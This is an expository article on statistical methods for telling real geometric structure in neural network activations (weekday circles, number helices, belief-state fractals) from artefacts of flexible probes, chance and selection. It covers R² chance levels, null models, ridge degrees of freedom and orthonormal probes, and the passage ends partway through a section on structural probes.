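# Testing for geometric structure in neural network representations, and telling it from noise

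## What a claim about geometric structure says, and how it can be wrong

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers on the way to its output. Each list can be treated as a point in space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix one in a room. Nobody can picture a space with several thousand dimensions, but the same formulas for distance and angle apply there. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, look at how these points lie relative to one another, and they have reported several recognisable shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found the days of the week on a circle in several language models, which are networks trained to predict text. Other groups have reported numbers on a helix, and maps of the world that a simple formula recovers from a network's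 activity when it processes place names.

Some of these shapes are properties of the network. Others come from the fitting procedure or from chance, or were already in the training text. A plot of a circle looks much the same in every case. To tell these cases apart, we first need to state the claim exactly.

### Seven weekdays as seven points

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 32 layers in sequence. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. The length of an activation is d, so here d = 4,096.

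Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, wrote 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and filled each with each day of the week in turn, making 140 prompts. Monday's centroid is the average of the 20 activations for Monday. The seven days give seven centroids, each a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

A claim about centroids is a claim about averages, so it can be true even when individual activations are widely scattered. On ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the activations for a single weekday typically lay 0.65 circle-radii from their centroid, while neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 radii apart. Seven separate dots in a figure can therefore represent seven overlapping clouds. Most of the spread was harmless, because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. When the researchers subtracted that common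 shift, the typical distance from the centroid fell to 0.23 radii.

A subspace is a flat part of the larger space, such as a line, a plane, or the equivalent with more dimensions. Any seven points, measured from their common mean, fit into a six-dimensional subspace, just as any three points fit on a sheet of paper. The seven weekday centroids would therefore fit into six of the 4,096 dimensions however they were arranged. The full claim that they form a circle is much stronger. It requires that one plane hold most of the variation among the centroids, and that within this plane the days run in calendar order, about equally far from the centre and about 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart.

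Each part of that claim can be wrong on its own. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in one set of prompts, which is roughly even. They also checked the order without choosing a plane. In the full space, the shortest closed route through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 different closed routes, so days placed at random would pass this check about once in 360 tries. Passing is good evidence for the order but no evidence for roundness, because a long thin loop would also pass.

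### Readable and arranged

Researchers usually look for such figures with a probe, a function fitted to predict some property of the input from the activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant. To test for a weekday circle, the researcher assigns each day a target position on a circle of radius 1 and fits the matrix that brings the activations closest to those targets.

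R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the probe accounts for. The squared distances of the seven target positions from their centre add up to 7. If the probe's squared errors add up to 0.7, then R² = 1 − 0.7/7 = 0.9. If they add up to 10, R² is −0.43, which is worse than always predicting the centre.

A high R² shows that a simple formula can recover the weekday from the activation, but it does not show that the activations themselves lie on a circle. Seven points are enough for a counterexample. Each day lies on its own axis, at right angles to all the others, at the distance from the origin given in the table.

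| Day | Distance along its own axis | Matrix entries for that axis | Where the day lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | (1.000, 0.000) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 6 | (0.104, 0.130) | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 3 | (−0.074, 0.325) | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | 7 | (−0.129, 0.062) | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 2 | (−0.450, −0.217) | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 5 | (−0.045, −0.195) | (−0.22, −0.97) |
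| Sunday | 4 | (0.156, −0.195) | (0.62, −0.78) |

These points do not form a circle in weekday order. Monday's nearest neighbour is Friday, 2.2 units away, while Tuesday is 6.1 units away, and only Thursday is farther. Yet the matrix sends all seven days to evenly spaced places on a perfect circle in calendar order, with R² = 1. A matrix with different entries sends the same points to an equally perfect circle in alphabetical order. The circle comes from the targets used to fit the matrix, so the fit shows only that the seven points differ enough for a matrix to map each one separately.

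This gap is general, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the algebra. Suppose a probe direction w reads a property from an activation h through the product wᵀh. If we stretch and shear the whole space with any invertible matrix A, h becomes Ah. Replacing w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw then leaves the product unchanged. We therefore cannot use readability to distinguish a circle from a flattened ellipse, or from any other shape that stretching and shearing can produce from it.

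A linear probe can recover a value accurately even when the points representing it don't lie on a straight line. For example, the points (t, cos t, sin t) form a helix, yet the first coordinate alone gives t exactly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions.

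*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, expresses the distinction as two definitions. A concept is readable if some formula from a stated class, usually linear formulas, recovers its value within a stated error. Its geometry is the path that the average activation follows when that concept varies and everything else stays fixed. A linear probe uses only a few directions, so the path can have any shape in the remaining directions without changing the probe's accuracy. Inferring readability from geometry is safer, at least for averages. For example, if seven centroids sit at separate places on a circle, two coordinates are enough to tell them apart.

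Neither property shows that the network uses the information. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic in three language models and tested separately whether a concept was decodable, whether its activations had a specific shape, whether the shape belonged to that concept or to a related one, and whether the model's output depended on it. Each test case combined a model, a task, a layer, a concept and a way of preparing the data. On unaltered activations, 89% of 1,620 cases were decodable. Of the 1,330 cases that reached the third test, 46 passed all four. The researchers call that count conservative because a case has to clear a threshold at every stage, but looser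 thresholds would have to pass many more cases to close the gap.

### What a score has to beat

Since R² = 1 can mean so little, researchers compare it with other scores, most simply the probe's R² on fresh data. They might fit the probe on 112 of the 140 weekday prompts (the training data) and score it on the other 28 (the held-out data). If R² were 0.99 on the training data but 0.1 on the held-out data, the probe would have mostly memorised its examples.

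Researchers can also use a null model, which is data or a whole network made to lack the claimed structure while resembling the original in other ways. The p-value is the share of all results, including the real one, that are at least as good as the real one. If 9 of 999 shuffled versions of the data match or beat the real score, then p = 10/1,000 = 0.01. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05.

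A small p-value is evidence only against the null model that produced it, and the points in the table show how much the choice of null model matters. Suppose each point stands for 20 prompts clustered tightly around it. Held-out prompts land close to their own day's point, so the circle also fits fresh data. Shuffling the day labels prompt by prompt makes the held-out score collapse, so the circle looks highly significant. A second test keeps each day's prompts together and shuffles only which day goes to which place on the circle. Only this test bears on the arrangement of the days, and its result is not significant, because all 5,040 assignments fit about equally well.

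### Five sources of false shapes

1. A flexible fit: a matrix that takes 4,096 numbers to two has 8,192 adjustable entries, and seven centroids on a circle give it only 14 numbers to match.
2. High dimension: directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so tidy figures appear for free, and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that even totally random concepts formed simplices, the many-dimensional relatives of the triangle.
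3. Searching over many options: someone who tries 10 planes in each of 32 layers makes 320 attempts, and at a threshold of p < 0.05 about 16 of them will succeed by luck.
4. Structure already in the inputs: the names of the months follow a yearly cycle in how often they occur near one another in text, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the month circle in simple word embeddings, which learn from nothing except such co-occurrences.
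5. Smooth variation along an ordered variable: when neighbouring years or ages have similar activations, the main directions of variation tend to come out as waves, and a plot of one wave against another shows arcs and loops.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "active" regions because the standard analysis of the day searched many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. Its researchers fed the model 300 sentences from film reviews and tested the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlated with whether the review was favourable, at p < 0.05, but none remained significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. The researchers consider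 it harder to deal with an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than the effect in a random network.

Structure in the inputs leads to a different mistake, which is to conclude that the network built the circle in order to calculate with it. The circle is real and will turn up again in new data and in other models, but that conclusion may be false. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that ordered circles of months can emerge when a network merely compresses many correlated one-dimensional features, without using the circle in any calculation. The pattern is also hard to remove from the data. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size because many other words also vary with the season. A network may still use a circle it inherits from the data, but finding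 the circle does not show whether it does.

Researchers use such figures both to explain models and to control them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model determines where to break a line by rotating the curve for characters so far against the curve for line width, until the two match near the end of the line. If the curves were artefacts, this explanation would fail. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through weekday centroids and steered a model by moving its activation along the curve. The model's answer shifted through the days in order, whereas a straight path between the same two centroids made it jump. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output barely changed near each weekday and changed abruptly in between. They found no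 evidence that the points between weekdays represented times of day or uncertainty between two days. The seven centroids do form a ring, but the curve between them may be only the researchers' interpolation.

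## How free parameters fit a shape to noise

The seven weekdays in the table fell on a perfect circle because the matrix had more adjustable entries than there were coordinates to match. Counting entries and coordinates in the same way also shows what score pure noise reaches when the fit is good but not perfect.

### Equations and unknowns

Suppose a researcher records n activations and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns. A second matrix Z, with n rows and k columns, holds the target coordinates. For a circle k = 2, and the row for a day at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ). The matrix W of a general linear probe then has d rows and k columns. Least squares, the usual fitting method, chooses the W that minimises the sum of squared differences between XW and Z. (If we first subtract the mean from every column of X and Z, we can drop the probe's constants.)

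Each target coordinate gives n equations, one per activation, in d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant). Suppose n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning none lies in the flat subspace through the others. The equations then have an exact solution for any targets, so the training R² is 1 whether Z holds a circle, a spiral or random digits.

Seven weekday centroids can meet this condition in six dimensions, so in 4,096 dimensions, for any order of the days, some W maps them exactly onto a circle. The activations for the 140 individual prompts behind the centroids meet it too, so a probe fitted to them could put every prompt exactly on its target, even with shuffled day labels. Infinitely many matrices would do this, and standard software returns the one with the smallest entries.

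To prevent an exact fit to arbitrary targets, researchers collect more activations than dimensions, or they first reduce the number of dimensions, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds perpendicular directions, the principal components, and ranks them by how much of the data's variance lies along each. Researchers keep the first few dozen. Even with these precautions, a fit to noise still scores well above zero.

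### The chance level of a probe

Suppose we fit a linear probe to predict an unrelated target from n activations, each reduced to p numbers. The n target values form a vector in n-dimensional space, and subtracting their mean restricts that vector to n − 1 dimensions. The p predictors are also vectors in this space, and everything the probe can output lies in the p-dimensional subspace they span. R² is the fraction of the target vector's squared length that lies in that subspace.

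If the target points in a random direction, its squared length is split evenly, on average, among any n − 1 perpendicular axes, so each axis gets 1/(n − 1) of it. Since p of the axes lie inside the subspace, the expected training R² is p/(n − 1).

With 50 principal components and 200 prompts, the chance R² is 50/199, or about 0.25. Single runs on normally distributed noise have a standard deviation of about 0.04 around that value, so a reported R² of 0.3 would be unremarkable. The chance level rises to 0.50 with 100 components and to 1 with 199. On fresh data, the 50-component probe would have an R² of about −0.34, because weights fitted to the noise in one sample only add error in the next.

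A standard correction, the adjusted R², moves the chance level to zero. For n prompts and p components, it equals 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1), so a raw score of 0.40 from 200 prompts and 50 components becomes 0.20.

The formula only works if n counts independent cases, and in a test for a shape those are often the concept's values rather than the prompts. Suppose a researcher has 140 prompts about weekdays and keeps the six components that best separate the days. In a test of whether activations carry any information about the day, n is 140 and the chance level is 6/139, or about 0.04. In a test of whether the days sit in calendar order on a circle, n is 7, so the chance level is 6/6 = 1 however many prompts the researcher adds.

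### Effective degrees of freedom

Counting parameters gives the degrees of freedom for plain least squares, but not for methods that constrain the weights. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) uses a definition that covers both: the covariance between each observation and its fitted value, summed over all data points and divided by the noise variance. Changing an observation hardly moves its fitted value in a stiff fit, but moves it by the same amount in an exact fit. For least squares with p independent predictors, the definition gives p degrees of freedom, plus one if the model has an intercept.

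The degrees of freedom also measure how much the training error understates the fit's error. If we draw new noise at the same inputs, the expected total squared error rises by 2σ² times the degrees of freedom, where σ² is the noise variance.

Ridge regression lowers the degrees of freedom without dropping any predictors. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights. Its effect is easiest to see along the principal components. Let λ be an eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is the sum of squares of the centred data along one component. Least squares reproduces the part of the target that lies along that component in full. Ridge reproduces only a fraction λ/(λ + α) of it. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions:

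df(α) = Σ λ/(λ + α)

Suppose that, of the 50 components, ten have λ = 1,000 and forty have λ = 10. With α = 0, df is 50. With α = 100, each of the ten strong components contributes 0.91 and each of the forty weak ones 0.09, for a total of 12.7. The expected training R² on noise falls from 0.25 to about 0.08. (It is not exactly df/(n − 1), because a component with fraction s contributes s(2 − s) to the expected R² rather than s.)

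Ridge mostly suppresses directions in which the activations vary little, since reading a value off such a direction takes large weights. This limits some of the extreme stretching that produced the weekday circle. An orthonormal probe would rule out that stretching entirely, but ridge still allows it, and with a small enough α the fit is again nearly exact.

### Predicting the activations from the shape

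A researcher can also run the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the m centroids from q features of the proposed shape, such as cos θ and sin θ for a circle. R² is then the share of the centroids' variance that the shape accounts for, called the reverse predictivity. This test is much harder to pass than a probe, which needs only some combination of directions that yields a circle. Variation in every other direction now lowers R².

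If the centroids are isotropic noise, with no preferred direction, the features are expected to explain q/(m − 1) of the variance among them, because the features span q of the m − 1 available dimensions. For a circle through ten digits, this chance level is 2/9, or 0.22, so a circle that explains a quarter of the variance is hardly better than chance. For nine independent features through 100 numbers, it is 9/99, or 0.09.

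How far a single noise sample is from this average depends on how many directions share the variance. If thousands share it equally, the ten-digit circle's share will stay close to 0.22. If one direction holds nearly all of it, the circle will account for more than half the variance in about 9% of noise samples. The average holds only if the centroids are independent of one another, but neighbouring numbers often have similar activations, which raises the share of any slowly varying feature.

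The share also has an upper limit, which is the share held by the first q principal components. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that no q-dimensional subspace can hold more variance. Suppose a circle accounts for 50% of the variance among ten digits and the first two components account for 60%. The circle has covered about three quarters of the distance from the chance level of 22% to the most that any two features could reach. If the first two components held 95%, the same 50% would be a poor result.

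Kutluozen and colleagues compared the two directions in a simulation where they knew the right answer. They passed points from a square through a fixed set of 256 random cosines and then through a small network. By a width of about 100, a linear probe could recover the points almost perfectly whether the network's weights were random or trained. In the reverse fit at a width of 1,024, the square's two coordinates accounted for about 20% of the variance in the random network, but 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. They accounted for 78% in a network trained without that penalty, although the probe's R² was still 1.000.

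In the random network, the square's coordinates explained 20% of the variance. The first two principal components, which set the ceiling for any two features, explained only 25%, so the coordinates captured about four fifths of the maximum. A random network preserves much of the arrangement of its inputs, so a share near the ceiling is evidence about geometry but not evidence that training produced it.

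### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used the reverse fit for a well-known claim, that language models represent numbers on a helix. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums a + b, with both numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation on the first number as a matrix times nine features:

- the number a itself;
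- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The line plus a single period would give an ordinary helix, and the researchers call the version with four periods a generalised helix. At T = 2 the sine is sin(πa), which is zero for every whole number a, so only eight of the nine features are independent. The line and the sine of period 100 are strongly correlated (−0.78 over 0 to 99), but each still adds a dimension.

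The 10,000 sums produced only 100 distinct activations on the first number, because the prompt was fixed and these models process text from left to right, so the activation there cannot depend on the second number. The chance level is therefore 8/99, or about 8% of the variance. The researchers reduced the activations to 100 principal components before fitting, which discards nothing at this position because 100 points span at most 99 dimensions around their mean.

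They judged each fit mainly by its effect on the model's output, rather than by the share of variance it explained. They ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced the activation on a′ with the helix's prediction for a, and recorded how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it is converted to a probability. For comparison, they inserted the real activation, its first nine principal components, a version of the fit without the linear term ("circle"), and a polynomial with nine powers of a. The table gives the average rise for GPT-J, using the best layer for each fit.

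| Task | Helix | Circle | Polynomial | Nine components | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| 1.5 × a | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| solve x − a = 0 for x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

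The first row is strong evidence for the helix. The nine principal components necessarily capture at least as much variance as the eight-dimensional helix, yet the helix did more to restore the right answer, so it must lie closer to the directions that matter for addition. The linear term contributed little, since the circle alone reached 6.83. On three of the other tasks the helix did worse than the components, and for division by 5 it only matched the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that number representations probably have structure that the helix misses.

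They also checked whether eight features could have fitted anything. When they fitted the helix with the numbers in random order, inserting its predictions had no relevant effect, as we would expect from a chance level of 8%. When they fitted it on 80% of the numbers and inserted predictions for the other 20%, the helix still did better than the principal components. Finally, they left out 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, and fitted a helix of period 100 to the rest. The missing numbers were roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95.

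A side experiment in the same paper shows how differently the probe direction behaves. From the first 50 principal components for the same 100 numbers, a linear fit reached R² = 0.997. The chance level for 50 components and 100 points is 50/99, so a random ordering of the numbers would already score about 0.5. The real score is far higher, but it still leaves a typical error of 1.6 units on a scale from 0 to 99. That is too coarse for arithmetic. When the researchers did sums by adding positions along the fitted line, they got fewer than 20% right, against more than 80% for GPT-J itself. (A later comparison of rival shapes by Kumar and colleagues refined the helix into a ribbon, whose radius changes with the number, or a torus.)

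### Belief states, where the data outnumber the dimensions

A probe is much better evidence when the points far outnumber the dimensions. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and update it after every token.

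Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Before seeing any token, an observer believes each state has a probability of one third. After an A, the probabilities are (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if a B follows, they become about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal inside it.

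The transformer read at most ten tokens, and each of its activations had 64 numbers. With three possible tokens, there are 88,572 different contexts of one to ten tokens, and the researchers fitted one linear map from the activations to the beliefs over all of them. The three probabilities in each belief add up to 1, so only two are independent, and the map has only 130 free numbers to match 177,144. The chance level is 64/88,571, or less than 0.001. The fitted points still reproduced the fractal in detail.

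The controls matched what these proportions predict. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the fitted map placed every point at the centre of the triangle, because the mean is the best guess for a target unrelated to the input. A fit to seven weekdays would still have produced a perfect circle even with the days shuffled. A map fitted on 20% of the data had about the same error on the remaining 80%. This split is less strict than it sounds, because contexts that differ only in their earliest tokens have nearly the same belief. For a held-out context of ten tokens, eight others share its last eight tokens, and there is about an 83% chance that the training set contains at least one of them.

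Plentiful data rule out memorising, but a readout could still succeed on a network that has learned nothing, as it did on the random network of Kutluozen and colleagues, whose features were rich enough. The control for this is a series of snapshots from training, in which the fractal emerged gradually and the error fell as the transformer got better at predicting the next token.

In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two the network represents. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In this process, different beliefs often imply the same prediction. No single layer's activations gave a good fit, but the concatenated activations of all layers did. Distances between the represented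 beliefs followed the true distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

This second result has a smaller margin over chance. The process has only 36 distinct belief states. Two tokens and ten positions allow at most 2,046 contexts, and four layers of 64 numbers make 256 predictors. If the predictors are all independent, the chance level is at least 0.125, more than a hundred times the level for Mess3.

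*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up on Mess3, used PCA alone, which is not fitted to beliefs. The fractal still appeared in the final layer, so the regression cannot have created it. A second fractal with a markedly different shape appeared partway through the network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the linear fit to two processes that influence each other and reported an R² of at least 0.992 for both by the end of training.

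The ratio of data points to free parameters is even less favourable in large language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models that they had not been trained to predict. For their main model, with d = 4,096, they fitted least squares on 1,000 token positions per sequence. With more dimensions than positions, least squares could fit any target perfectly on the training data, so only the other 4,000 positions could test the fit. On those, the best layers reached R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled or random beliefs scored very low.

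The low scores for shuffled beliefs make the result look more reliable than it is. Balcells and colleagues also fed the models sequences of independent tokens, which have none of the process's longer-range structure, and computed the belief from the last few tokens. In three of the four families of processes, probes recovered even these beliefs surprisingly well. When the belief depended on the last token alone, the R² was nearly perfect for every kind of sequence because, as with the weekdays, two or three distinct points are easy to separate in thousands of dimensions. The evidence that the models actually track beliefs is the gap in R² between real and simplified sequences, which was present for most processes but smaller than the raw R² suggests.

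The fit is weaker in more natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on documents steered by a hidden variable with eight states. A ridge regression fitted on 4,000 documents and scored on 1,000 others reached an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The ridge penalty and large test set limit how much memorising could inflate this modest score, so it is easier to interpret than a training R² of 1 on seven centroids.

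### Choices that no parameter count shows

All these chance levels assume that the researcher chose the features, the layer and everything else before seeing the data. If any of those choices depends on the data, the fit has more degrees of freedom than its formula shows.

Tibshirani calculated the effect of searching for predictors in a simple case. With 100 observations of pure noise and 100 perpendicular predictors, keeping only the predictors whose coefficients exceed one standard deviation of the noise leaves about 32. Those 32 would account for 32% of the variance if they had been chosen in advance, but they account for 80% because they were chosen for having the largest coefficients. The fit has about 80 degrees of freedom, and nearly 50 of them come from the search. In a small simulated regression with real signal, a procedure that kept just under three predictors out of ten used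 about nine degrees of freedom.

Choosing the best-fitting period can also fit a shape to noise. Over 100 numbers, 49 periods complete a whole number of cycles and supply both a sine and a cosine. If a principal component is pure noise, a period fixed in advance accounts for an average of 2/99 of its variance, or 2%. The best of the 49 accounts for about 9%, as much as nine features fixed in advance. The best four together account for about 27%, compared with 8% for four fixed in advance. The gain from choosing is smaller when one period has to fit many components at once, and larger when the researcher also chooses the component.

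The other choices multiply the number of possible plots. Ten principal components form 45 pairs. Plotting each pair at 28 layers and three token positions, with and without rescaling the activations to unit length, gives 7,560 plots. A paper that shows the roundest of these will describe it as a fit with two components, which leaves out the selection from 7,560 plots.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that groups the features of a pretrained language model into clusters and looks for clusters whose activations fill a simplex, as beliefs would. But features that cover different ranges of one contextual variable can also fill a simplex. Only one cluster had support from both a prediction test and an intervention on the model.

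Kantamneni and Tegmark made several choices after seeing their data, all openly reported. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in a frequency analysis of the numbers 0 to 360, though the peak at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They chose the period 100 partly for its magnitude and partly because we write numbers in base 10. When they tested fewer than four periods, they kept the combination with the largest effect on the output, and their table uses the best layer for each fit. Choosing the best layer favours all five fits in the table alike, so it has little effect on the comparison, but choosing the periods favours only the helix and the circle. Fitting the helix to numbers in random order shows that eight fixed features are not too flexible, but a control for the choice of periods would also have to search for the best periods in the shuffled data.

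## Orthonormal and general linear probes: what each keeps and loses

The matrix that put the seven weekdays of the opening table on a perfect circle kept Monday's axis at full length and shrank Thursday's to a seventh of its length. An orthonormal probe cannot rescale axes unevenly. It reads the activations along perpendicular directions of unit length and may then scale the whole picture by a single factor. This makes it the natural choice for claims about distances and angles. However, it has a loophole in high dimensions, and some researchers doubt that the distances it preserves have much bearing on what a network computes.

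### The constraint

The probe's k directions are the columns of a d × k matrix Q that satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that every column has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The probe maps a mean-centered activation x to s·Qᵀx, where the single number s sets the scale.

If k = d, Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it preserves every distance and angle. If k < d, the probe discards the part of each activation that lies outside its k-dimensional subspace. Before scaling, this projection can reduce the distance between two activations but cannot increase it.

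Orthonormality hardly changes the number of free parameters. A general linear probe has dk of them, and the constraint removes k(k + 1)/2. For d = 4,096 and k = 2, it removes three (two lengths and one right angle), leaving 8,189 of 8,192, and allowing a common scale adds one back. Seven weekdays are still too few to determine these parameters. The constraint matters because, within a fixed plane, it prevents the probe from amplifying a weak direction relative to a strong one.

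For example, suppose the activations lie on an ellipse, at (10 cos θ, sin θ) for evenly spaced angles θ, and the target is the circle (cos θ, sin θ). A general linear probe divides the first coordinate by 10 and reaches R² = 1. A probe limited to a rotation and a single scale factor s fits best with no rotation, and its average squared error is then ½[(10s − 1)² + (s − 1)²]. This is smallest at s = 11/101, where it equals 81/202. The variance of the target is 1, so R² = 1 − 81/202 = 121/202, or about 0.60. The fitted figure is still ten times as long as it is wide, reaching 1.09 along one axis and 0.11 along the other, while the target reaches 1 along both.

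An ellipse with axes in the ratio ρ to 1 scores (1 + ρ)²/(2(1 + ρ²)). An ellipse twice as long as it is wide is visibly flattened but still scores 0.90. A straight segment, the most flattened case, scores 0.50, so 0.60 is close to the worst possible result.

### Fitting the probe in either direction

A researcher can fit either an orthonormal or a general linear probe to predict the activations from the shape or the shape from the activations. With an orthonormal matrix, only the fit that predicts the activations has a simple formula.

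To place the shape into activation space, we look for the Q and s that minimise ‖X − sZQᵀ‖², the total squared distance between the activations in X and the target points in Z after Qᵀ has carried them into d dimensions. Expanding the square gives

‖X‖² − 2s·tr(QᵀXᵀZ) + s²‖Z‖²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Carrying the shape into activation space does not change its size, so only the middle term depends on Q, and the best Q makes that trace as large as possible.

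The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation, a set of non-negative stretches and another rotation. For XᵀZ, it gives UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ holds the stretches σ₁, …, σₖ, called the singular values. Nie, Zhang and Li (2017), in *A generalized power iteration method for solving quadratic problem*, show that Q = UVᵀ maximizes the trace. For any orthonormal Q, the trace is a sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a number no larger than 1, and Q = UVᵀ makes all those numbers equal to 1. The best scale is then (σ₁ + … + σₖ)/‖Z‖², and the shape accounts for a share (σ₁ + … + σₖ)²/(‖X‖²‖Z‖²) of the variance in the activations. Statisticians call this kind of fit an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which goes back to psychometrics in the 1950s and 1960s.

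The opposite fit minimises ‖sXQ − Z‖², the error of the projected activations. Now the size of XQ depends on the plane, because some planes catch more of the variance than others, and for k < d there is generally no closed formula. Nie and colleagues solve the version with s = 1 by iteration. They start from a random orthonormal Q and compute

M = 2(γI − XᵀX)Q + 2XᵀZ,

where γ is any number larger than the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. They then decompose M into UΣVᵀ, replace Q with UVᵀ, and repeat. The error never rises from one step to the next, and the procedure settles at a local minimum. In their trials a large number of random starts all reached the same error, so they conjecture that the minimum is global, but they do not prove it.

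### The loophole

An orthonormal projection can make an ellipse look like a circle, just as an elliptical plate looks circular from an angle that shortens its long axis. Suppose the 10-to-1 ellipse lies in a space with a third dimension in which nothing varies. The directions (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular and have unit length (up to rounding), and projecting onto them sends every point (10 cos θ, sin θ, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). The projected activations match the circle with R² = 1, even though the probe is strictly orthonormal.

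An orthonormal probe with a common scale can reproduce any figure that a general linear probe with k output dimensions can produce, provided the activations leave at least k directions empty, meaning they do not vary along them. We shrink the general probe's matrix until it stretches no vector, add components in the empty directions to make its columns orthonormal, and use the common scale to undo the shrinking. Seven centroids in 4,096 dimensions occupy six directions and leave 4,090 empty, so the orthonormal constraint alone does not rule out any false circle among weekday centroids.

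The share of variance a projection keeps reveals when a circle comes from the choice of view. The tilted view of the ellipse keeps 2/101 of its variance, about 2%. For the seven points in the opening table, an orthonormal projection followed by one scale can still show a perfect circle in calendar order, but that plane holds at most 7% of the variance among the days.

Placing the circle into activation space solves this problem, because any variance the circle misses counts as error. The ellipse scores 0.60 however many dimensions surround it. The opening table's points score 0.33 with the days in calendar order and between 0.30 and 0.33 in every other order, so calendar order has no advantage. Researchers who prefer to project should report the share of variance in the plane, or at least the scale. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) compares a network's representations of clean and disturbed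 inputs using rotation and one scale. It reports the fitted scale beside every result, so readers can tell a uniform change in size from a change in shape.

### Rotation and scaling in the structural probe

The best-known experiment on orthogonality in probing comes from research on grammar. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which every word except the root depends on another. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked", so "the" and "barked" are two steps apart. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, a matrix B fitted so that the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between two words' activations, hᵢ and hⱼ, approximates the number of steps between the words in the tree. A companion probe uses ‖Bhᵢ‖² to approximate each word's depth in the tree.

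Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split B into its singular value decomposition UDVᵀ. They dropped the final rotation U because it doesn't affect distances. This left a rotation Vᵀ followed by 1,024 scaling factors, one for each dimension of the model they studied (the large version of BERT, a 24-layer language model from 2018). They fitted both parts by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushed V towards orthogonality.

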